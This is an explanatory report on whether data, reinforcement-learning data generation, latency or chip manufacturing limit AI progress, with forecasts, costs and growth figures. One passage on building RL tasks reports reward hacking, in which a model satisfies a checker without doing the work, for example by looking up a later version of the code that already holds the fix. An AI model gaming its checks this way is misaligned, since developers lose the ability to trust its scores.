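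Images and video are another large source. The 2022 paper estimated that the internet held between 8 and 23 trillion images. At about 30 tokens per image, the rule of thumb in the 2024 update, that is between 240 and 690 trillion tokens, about as much as the text on the indexed web. It is much less certain how much training on images improves a model's use of language. The 2024 paper cites some evidence that mixing text with other kinds of data helps, but says researchers need more experiments to measure the benefit.

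Private text is even more plentiful. Social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, by the same paper's estimate, and using all this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that anyone would do this, because it would seriously violate users' privacy and because the text is split among competing companies. Licensed text raises fewer legal problems, but there is less of it. Tramel estimates that forums and social sites could license 1 to 2 trillion tokens and publishers at most 1 trillion, compared with about 15 trillion available from filtering Common Crawl.

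The shortage is worse in languages other than English. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. That share of the indexed web is under 7 trillion tokens before filtering, less than half of Llama 3's dataset.

### Text that models write

Developers can also have models produce the text. In early attempts, they asked a model to write textbooks from scratch. Microsoft used about 7 billion tokens of such text for its Phi-1 model in 2023 and about 400 billion for Phi-4 in 2024. Tramel argues that this approach does not reach the trillions of tokens that leading models need, because nobody can list everything a model should know.

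Rephrasing is easier to scale. A small model rewrites an existing web page, for example as questions and answers or as a teaching passage, while keeping the facts. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), this covers more topics at a lower cost than asking a large model to invent material. In Tramel's summary of its results, a model trained on 23 billion tokens of this text matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of an ordinary web dataset. Rewriting the text and training on it took 14% to 17% as much compute as the ordinary run.

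The rewriting takes little compute because generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter of the generating model, a third of what training takes per token. Tramel's example is Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, which has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Generating the synthetic part with a 12-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 12e9 × 1.9e12, or about 4.6e22 FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset takes about 3e23 FLOP, so the generation takes about 15% as much compute as the training.

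Synthetic text works best mixed with real text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares about 600 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on web text, synthetic text or a mixture. According to Tramel, synthetic text alone did no better than ordinary web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text let models learn five to ten times faster. A large share of textbook-style text in the mixture made models worse, but a large share of rephrased text did not.

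Rephrasing adds no facts, so it is more like improved repetition than a new source of text. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, found that training once on ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite. Rephrasing therefore eases a shortage of tokens more than a shortage of knowledge. Synthetic code is a partial exception, since a developer can run it to check that it works. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of check on a much larger scale.

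### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature*. They took OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model then predicted the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model trained on that dataset and produced another, and so on. Later generations got worse at predicting the original articles and began to produce text that the first model would never have written.

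Rare facts show the mechanism most clearly. Suppose one document in a million mentions some fact, and a model produces 500,000 documents that otherwise reflect its training data perfectly. There is about a 60% chance that none of them mentions the fact. A successor trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact or pass it on. More rare material disappears over many generations, and Shumailov and colleagues proved that in simple mathematical cases all variety is eventually lost.

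The result depends on each generation's data replacing the last. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into the data at every generation, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. Developers work more like this, because they keep old text. For example, the copy of Common Crawl that Mohri and colleagues used dates entirely from before 2023.

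Researchers have also meant different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any loss of quality to errors that grow without limit. They point out that in an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, the models' prediction errors rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which counts as collapse under only some of the definitions. They consider the catastrophic forms of collapse avoidable but take the loss of rare cases seriously.

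Some theoretical results are less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a simplified model, that mixing real and synthetic data does not remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. But it keeps the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has run out of good real text is instead choosing whether to add synthetic text to the real text they already have. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation protects well-behaved models but that collapse can still occur in others. The theory therefore gives no general guarantee that careful rephrasing is safe. The best evidence that it is safe is that developers have trained good models on trillions of tokens of rephrased text.

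### How much text developers use

Open developers' published training-set sizes show how much of the stock of text they have used. Schaeffer and colleagues give the sizes for Meta's models, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives the size for Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two entries for 2026 come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

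| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 | 2023 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

If the largest datasets grew 2.4 times a year from the size of Llama 3's, they would hold about 120 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. No figure in the table is close to that. The leading closed developers do not publish the sizes of their datasets, and the range calculated above for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size, 58 to 180 trillion tokens, depends on guesses about how much they overtrain and how much of the compute went to pretraining.

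The 2022 forecast was nearly right about the date. At about 0.8 words per token, Llama 3's dataset held about 12 trillion words, more than the 9 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues had judged good enough. It appeared in 2024, the median year in their forecast. Qwen3's dataset held about 29 trillion words, well above the top of their range. Developers could exceed the estimate partly because it was too low, since filtered web text was better than the forecasters had assumed. But good text did become scarce. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, which would make little sense if good web pages were plentiful. Since AI progress did not slow in 2024, the verdict on high-quality text is "bypassed".

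The 2024 forecast for all public text has not yet been tested. Its range of dates has only just begun, and even Qwen3's dataset equals about 12% of the effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues also did not predict that AI would stall when the text ran out. They named synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient use of data as likely ways around the shortage, and expected at least some to succeed because companies would spend far more on them as text grew scarce. Developers have since adopted all three, but it is uncertain how much they help at the largest scale. Patel and Han warn that pretraining gains would stall if synthetic text proved a poor substitute for real text, but their experiments did not test whether it is.

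## Does the speed of generating new data limit AI?

Reinforcement learning lets developers train a model on its own scored attempts at tasks as well as on existing text. This data has no fixed total, but it may arrive too slowly. Analysts have given several reasons why it might, including how little a model learns from a pass or fail mark and how long laboratory experiments take.

### How a model makes its own training data

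*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a training loop with three parts. A generator, which is a running copy of the model, receives a task and writes an attempt, often using software tools. An environment, such as an isolated computer holding a copy of a software project, runs the tools and scores the result, for example by the share of tests the new code passes. A trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and sends the new version back to the generator.

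Most open models use some variant of GRPO. The generator makes perhaps 16 attempts at the same task, and the trainer compares each score with the group's average, reinforcing the attempts above it and suppressing those below. If every attempt succeeds, or every one fails, all the scores equal the average and the group provides no training signal. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI, found that buyers want tasks on which at least 2% to 3% of attempts succeed.

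Because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, a developer can turn compute into data this way. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the model, according to Epoch AI. Go has a perfect checker and its games take little time, but most useful work has neither advantage.

### How little each attempt teaches

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how many bits of information a model can learn from its training data. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 carries about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimated that each pretraining token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the run. GPT-4 fits this estimate, since its roughly 1e12 parameters can hold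 about 3e13 bits and OpenAI trained it on about 1e13 tokens.

Grading an attempt only as pass or fail gives a model at most 1 bit of information, however long the attempt is. The model gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time, and at a 3% success rate the average is about 0.2 bits. Attempts at hard problems in 2025 ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord guessed that the longest software tasks took about a million. At that length, a model receives about a millionth as much information per token as in pretraining.

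These figures are upper limits, as Ord acknowledged, and a poor guide to how much a model actually learns. They also count all bits as equally valuable, though much of what pretraining teaches is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always worth knowing. Ord expected the low flow of information to make progress narrower, with models improving greatly at the tasks developers chose but gaining fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

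Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published the same month, estimated how much compute this would take. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, showed that using 100 times more compute to think about each question raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord inferred that matching one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a million times more.

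Early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started from almost nothing. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by about 9%. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning and pretraining using about equal compute, and from there another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might be possible, after which developers could no longer scale reinforcement learning without a large increase in total compute.

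Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The compute axis on OpenAI's chart has no numbers, and the curves have few points. In one published comparison, a different training method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching any given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, another model needed about 5 million.

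A deeper doubt was that reinforcement learning might only bring out what a model had already learned in pretraining, which would limit how much it could improve the model. The 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which models trained with reinforcement learning beat their pretrained versions when each had a few tries at a problem, but lost when each had many, somewhere between 8 and 400. The essay predicted that the uncertainty would last until about 2028.

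Events since then favour the optimists. Kourabi and Patel (2026) credit the major gains of late 2025 to more compute for reinforcement learning. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that it had used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. When Ord wrote, METR had found that the length of task models can complete was doubling every seven months. By November 2026, it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

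The verdict on this argument is "bypassed". A pass-or-fail result still gives a model very little information, but developers ran many more attempts and chose tasks that teach useful skills. However, outsiders can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better pretraining. Ord's claim that a further million-fold increase would be unaffordable also remains untested. It is hard to tell whether new abilities have become narrower, because developers have kept adding new kinds of tasks.

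### Who builds the tasks and checkers

Reinforcement learning worked best at first in areas such as mathematics and coding, where, as SemiAnalysis points out, a program can verify the answer. In other areas, someone has to build the task, the checker and often the software around them. For example, a supplier might copy a holiday-rental website and ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates.

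According to Barber and Denain, a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. Prices in China are similar. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on Chinese data companies, reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) for a complete record of a work task.

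Ensuring quality is the hard part. Models learn to satisfy a checker without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they could find experts fairly easily, and that the main bottleneck was managing them and checking their work. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese model developers have begun testing whether purchased data improves their models and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was very poor.

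*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that developers who save money on training tasks can lose more in wasted compute. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each half a million tokens long, and a million tokens cost $15. One pass over the task then costs $480, and reusing it in five training runs costs $2,400. A developer who saves a few hundred dollars on the task may waste most of that compute. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and the prices Barber and Denain found were mostly lower than that.

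The supply of expert work has grown quickly. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks and grade models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. AI model companies paid about 91% of it, and about two-thirds went to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. In October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network.

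This spending is large for a labour market but small for the AI industry. Mercor's annualised revenue was about $2 billion in June 2026. Anthropic alone was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If Mercor paid its contractors an average of $100 an hour, which is only a guess, its payments to them in the first half of the year would have covered full-time work for about 4,000 people.

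The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* objects that needing so much expert help is a bad sign, because a system that learned as people do would not need it. That may well be right about how today's models learn, but it doesn't follow that progress must be slow, since an inefficient way of learning still works as long as developers can afford it.

The argument about expert labour partly held. Good tasks and reliable checkers did become scarce, which affected some kinds of work more than others because progress was easier where work was easier to check. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the next growth in office work such as spreadsheets and expense reports, which takes more work to build for. But a shortage of experts has not stopped AI progress in general.

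### How long an attempt takes

More chips let a developer run more attempts in parallel, but they do not shorten an attempt in which each step depends on the last. Suppose a training run needs 500 updates, each update needs attempts by the latest version of the model, and an attempt takes 10 hours. The run takes 5,000 hours, or about 208 days, however many chips the developer owns. With 20-hour attempts it would take 417 days, which is longer than the roughly nine months that Epoch AI considers the economic limit for a run.

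The numbers are invented but plausible. Experiments cited in *Slowdown After 2028* ran for 150 to 450 updates. A model writing 50 tokens a second produces 1.8 million tokens in 10 hours, not far above Ord's guess for long tasks. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a related question, why progress hasn't slowed more when harder tasks take longer and use more compute before a model gets a grade. Goedecke discusses this puzzle in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*

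Developers can shorten the wait in several ways, shown here for the same example:

| Change | How it works | Time for 500 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Every update waits for a 10-hour attempt | 208 days |
| Faster token generation | Writing takes 2 hours instead of 8, and tools still take 2 | 83 days |
| Partial credit | A checker scores each two-hour stage | 42 days |
| Overlapping updates | The trainer updates every hour while other attempts continue | 21 days |
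| Shorter practice tasks | Each attempt takes one hour | 21 days |

Each change has a drawback. With overlapping updates, an attempt may begin under one version of the model and end ten versions later, so the trainer learns from the behaviour of outdated versions. Moderate lag does little harm, but too much impairs learning. Chen and colleagues capped it at 16 versions in their main runs. Partial credit can reward a plausible start to a bad plan. It often depends on a critic, a second model that estimates how well an unfinished attempt is going. The talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) covers both critics and version lag in training on long tasks.

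Practice on short tasks can help a model with longer ones because gains in reliability compound. A model that gets 99% of steps right, and can't recover from a mistake, has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues from this effect that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete. Short tasks may be a poor substitute for long ones when the difficulty lies in planning. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* says it is very unclear whether the problems developers are scaling up to will teach models anything notably different.

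The best public measurements of the delay come from Chen and colleagues, who trained open models on programming tasks. In a run with up to 128,000 tokens per attempt, one slow attempt took 7,500 seconds, a little over two hours. If all 500 updates in the example had to wait that long, the run would take 43 days. In another run, the generator started extra attempts and, once enough had finished, discarded the rest, which were 60% of all attempts. The researchers also describe a system that pauses slow attempts and resumes them in a later batch.

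Across these experiments the trainer sat idle for 30% to 74% of the time, but much of that idle time did not come from a basic limit on how fast data can be generated. The 74% figure came from tasks that were too easy. Every attempt succeeded on 55% of the problems, so the system discarded those results and the trainer ran short of useful data. In other runs the generator had too little computing power, which more chips could fix. Chips also run less efficiently in reinforcement learning, where Epoch AI assumes they reach 5% to 20% of peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. The same number of FLOP therefore takes roughly twice as much chip time.

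Long attempts make training slower and more expensive, but they have not visibly slowed progress. The verdict is "bypassed" for the task lengths that developers have trained on so far. Leading developers don't publish how long their attempts last or how many updates they make, so outsiders can't tell how much longer attempts could get before they slow progress. The delay also affects how quickly AI could speed up AI research.

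### The latency wall

Pretraining also has a serial limit, which Epoch AI's 2024 forecast called the latency wall. A trainer can process many tokens at once in a batch, but must update the model before starting the next batch. Larger batches help only up to a point, so training on much more data means running more batches in sequence. Each batch must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and chips need time to exchange results at every layer.

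Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer. A model with 700 trillion parameters would need 1.4e16 tokens at the usual 20 per parameter, or about 230 million batches. To finish in nine months, each batch could take only a tenth of a second, enough for about 840 layers. The run would use about 6e31 FLOP, and a larger run would take more than nine months regardless of the number of chips. In a cluster of 300 million H100s, sending results between servers would raise the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lower the cap to 7e30 FLOP.

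Epoch AI estimated that the latency wall lies between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP if batch size grows with the model. Even the lower figure is 15 times the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch considered feasible by 2030, and about 3,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training run. The wall has not yet been tested, and if training compute grows fourfold a year, runs would reach the lower figure around 2032. Developers could push the wall back by connecting servers more directly, putting more chips in each server or building models with fewer layers.

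### Trials in the physical world

A computer can run a simulation faster than real time, but it can't make cells divide or a dropped cup fall any faster. If each round of a biology experiment takes a week and depends on the previous one, 500 rounds take almost ten years. Running many experiments at once helps when laboratories can choose them in advance, but much less when each result determines what to try next.

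Robots can also practise in parallel, and their trials usually take minutes. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that robotics is limited by learning methods, not by hardware or data, because people need very little practice to do useful work with existing robots by remote control. If so, a system that learned as efficiently as people do would need few physical trials, though no one has yet built one.

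This argument has not yet been tested as a limit on AI progress in general, because leading developers have trained mostly on tasks done entirely on computers. Even the biology work that Barber and Denain mention, a partnership between Anthropic and the software company Benchling, concerns researchers' workflows. An AI that has to learn by running its own experiments is limited by how fast those experiments produce data, and more chips would help only where simulations are accurate enough to replace the experiments.

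## Did chip manufacturing hold AI back?

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments all run on the same kinds of chip, and those chips have been scarce. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the three main inputs to AI chips have all been in tight supply since 2023. Yet the world's stock of AI compute kept multiplying during those years.

### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors. It starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and builds up circuits on it in dozens of layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or add material. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print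 with it. TSMC then cuts each wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Chipmakers label each generation of the process with a size, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres, and call wafers from the newest generations leading-edge.

AI processors also need a fast supply of data, which they get from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically. Only three companies produce it in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

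The last main step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the processor sits beside the memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes a chip's processor dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages the chip about 8 weeks before. Each chip needs processor dies, memory and packaging, so a shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips.

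### Packaging

Packaging ran short first. In September 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet only about 80% of customer demand for CoWoS packaging and that the shortage should ease in about a year and a half. Packaging capacity is hard to expand quickly because a new facility needs specialised equipment from many suppliers and staff trained to use it.

Liu's timing was about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that in late 2024 and early 2025 the four big designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, and that the bottleneck eased during 2025 as TSMC added capacity.

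TSMC also expanded its packaging capacity faster than it had planned. In 2024, analysts projected that it could package 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and TSMC said it would increase capacity by 60% a year through 2026. The table compares these projections with later estimates. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the last column comes from analysts and the trade press. The 2026 figure is from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) by AsiaAI.FYI, a newsletter that summarises Taiwanese reporting.

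| End of year | Wafers a month, as planned in 2024 | Wafers a month, later estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 33,000–35,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | about 54,000 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | about 87,000 | about 130,000 |

TSMC will have expanded its CoWoS capacity about ninefold in three years, from around 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023. But in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, Wang (2026) reported that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, still called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026. The shortage therefore eased only temporarily in 2025, and perhaps only slightly. In its explorer, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' share of CoWoS supply was 80% to 85% after the easing, but another of its estimates puts their share for all of 2025 above 90%.

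Packaging should keep growing, though more slowly. TSMC reportedly plans at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028, which would be increases of about 54% and then 30%.

### Memory

Once TSMC could package more chips, memory became a tighter limit than packaging. Epoch AI had already reported in 2024 that manufacturers had nearly sold out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until 2026. SK Hynix, the market leader, expected demand for HBM to grow 60% a year.

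Demand then grew faster than that. Micron valued the world market for HBM at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, a rise of 94%, although higher prices may account for some of the increase. New chips also needed more HBM. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 63% of an AI chip's component costs by the end of 2025, while processor dies made up 13% to 14%.

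The shortage would have been worse if Chinese companies had still been buying. Samsung alone shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, just before new American export controls closed that market. American designers took the memory that the controls freed, and used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025.

The shortage has not yet eased. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and that the bottleneck should last through 2027, at least a year longer than the order books of 2024 suggested. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for the ASML machines to equip them. Companies rarely finance a supplier's factory when they can buy its product, so these reported offers are good evidence that customers would have bought more AI chips if manufacturers could have made them.

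### Leading-edge wafers

Leading-edge wafers differ from memory and packaging because AI companies share the supply with makers of phones, computers and networking equipment. In 2025, the four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. An AI company that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker, but one that needed more HBM had to wait for new capacity.

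In 2024, Epoch AI used this reasoning to judge that wafers were unlikely to be the main limit on AI chip production. It calculated that 2 million H100s would take only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. It thought AI chips might eventually dominate TSMC's newest factories, as Apple did in 2023 when it took about 90% of the 3-nanometre output, but it left that possibility out of its main forecast.

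The judgment held through 2025 but looks weaker in 2026. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre process, where capacity is scarcer. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers and packaging were all in short supply. AI chips now bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue, according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026).

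AI companies can outbid other customers for wafers only until AI chips take the entire supply. Epoch AI expected the supply of leading-edge wafers to grow 5% to 20% a year. If AI's use of them doubled each year from 12% of the supply in 2025, AI chips would take all of it in 2028 or 2029. After that, growth in AI computing output would depend on how fast TSMC and its rivals built factories and how much more computing designers got out of each wafer. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that if TSMC devoted all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below to AI chips until 2030, the largest feasible training run would be roughly ten times the size in Epoch AI's central forecast. Of the estimates in the forecasts, this comes closest to a true ceiling on chip output, and it is far above current use.

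### Why factories take years

How long a shortage lasts depends on how quickly manufacturers can add capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, which helps explain why TSMC could nearly double its packaging capacity in a year.

Expanding an existing wafer factory takes about two years, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI. The building, power and staff are already in place, so most of the time is spent on equipment. ASML and other suppliers take 12 to 18 months to deliver it. Engineers then install the machines and adjust them until enough of the dies on each wafer work.

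A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, because a company must choose a site, get permits and construct a building before it can install equipment. American chip factories took about 2.5 years on average to build between 2010 and 2020, and TSMC expected its Arizona factory to take about three. Federal environmental reviews could add years, though Epoch AI expected them to matter less under the current government.

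The same essay predicted that these delays would soon slow the growth of AI companies' compute. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to lead times, because the company first buys chips, then needs new data centers and eventually new factories. On the existing trend, a company would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer delays would push that back to about 2035.

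That slowdown hasn't clearly begun. Sales of AI compute show some signs of slower growth since 2024, but Epoch AI found that these signs were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had no recorded sales yet. The forecast for 2035 remains untested.

### How fast AI compute has grown

Several growth rates circulate, and they differ mainly because they cover different periods or measure different things.

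| Growth | What it measures | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 times a year | Compute of chips sold each quarter | 2023 |
| 3.3 times a year | Compute of chips sold each quarter | From 2022, including the 2023 surge |
| 2.5 times a year | Compute of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 |
| 3 times | All the AI compute in the world | During 2025 |
| 2.7 times | Compute newly installed in the year | 2025 compared with 2024 |

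Epoch AI presents the 3.3-fold figure as growth in the world's total computing capacity, but the trend line is fitted to quarterly sales. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total grows at the same rate, so the description is reasonable as a long-run average. But sales growth was not steady. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia and Google sold about 90,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 530,000 a year later, when the H100 had replaced the much slower A100 as Nvidia's main product. A trend that includes that jump overstates the current pace, so the 2.5-fold figure in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* is the better guide. All the sales figures count chips sold, which may not be in use until months later.

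By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, three times as many as a year earlier. About 13 million of those were sold in 2025. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, they will add about 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, expected almost exactly this. It assumed a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, growing 2.25-fold a year, which gives about 51 million by the end of 2026 and somewhat over 100 million a year later. The match is partly luck, because the forecast started too high and grew too slowly. Epoch AI's figures imply that the stock at the end of 2024 was nearer 7 million. The forecast expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year, with better chips accounting for the rest of the growth, whereas TSMC's packaging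 capacity grew nearly 1.9-fold in 2025.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 there would be enough chips for one developer to train a model on 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 100 million. The 20 million sold by the end of 2025 aren't directly comparable, because they are spread across all companies and all kinds of work. Epoch AI assumed that a developer could use about 80% of its own chips for training. If the developer held 25% of the world's chips, the middle of Epoch AI's 10% to 40% range, it could train on a fifth of the world's chips. The low end of the forecast would then require a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents, and the median would require 500 million.

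If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will pass 100 million in 2027 and 500 million in 2029. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year starting in 2026, the stock will pass 100 million in 2028 but still be under 300 million at the end of 2030. The forecast's wide range is therefore still reasonable. The outcome depends on whether factories can keep increasing output at close to their recent pace.

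Counts of H100-equivalents also leave out some of the improvement. Epoch AI converts chips by the number of 8-bit operations they can do, which doesn't account for memory speed, and running AI agents depends heavily on memory speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

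Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the compute sold since 2022, and most of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon develops Trainium with outside partners. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total compute of the previous quarter's shipments. That is nearly 50% more compute than Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 in B300s, its newest chip at the time.

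These chips do little to relieve a physical shortage, because they use the same TSMC wafers, packaging and memory as Nvidia's. Amazon recently obtained more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, leaving less for other customers. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported on December 4, 2026 that Broadcom also faced shortages of optical components and circuit boards.

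Google and Amazon save money by using their own chips. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's B300 is priced at about $43,000, while Google's TPU v7 costs about $11,700. That works out to roughly $17,000 per H100-equivalent for Nvidia's chip and $5,000 for Google's. Part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin, which Epoch AI describes as relatively high. The comparison ignores differences in memory, networking and software, so the TPU isn't necessarily three times better value for every job.

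### Ceiling, pace or price

Chip manufacturing has not capped AI progress. Each time an input ran short, manufacturers increased its supply, and the 2023 packaging shortage eased about when TSMC had said it would. The one hard limit in the forecasts, total output of leading-edge wafers, is still years away.

Limits on chip manufacturing have set much of the pace of AI progress. In 2025 memory suppliers had sold everything they could make, so a company with more money could buy chips that would otherwise have gone to a rival, but it could not add many to the world's total that year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, partly because it took a larger share of the chips.

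Scarcity has also raised prices, which determine who gets the chips. *‘Now, compute is revenue’* (Kelly, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's data-center revenue had risen 117% in a year, though that increase reflects more chips as well as their price. Packaging firms and makers of older kinds of chips have also raised prices, according to *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that TSMC may follow. Higher prices bring more supply, but only after the lead times have passed.

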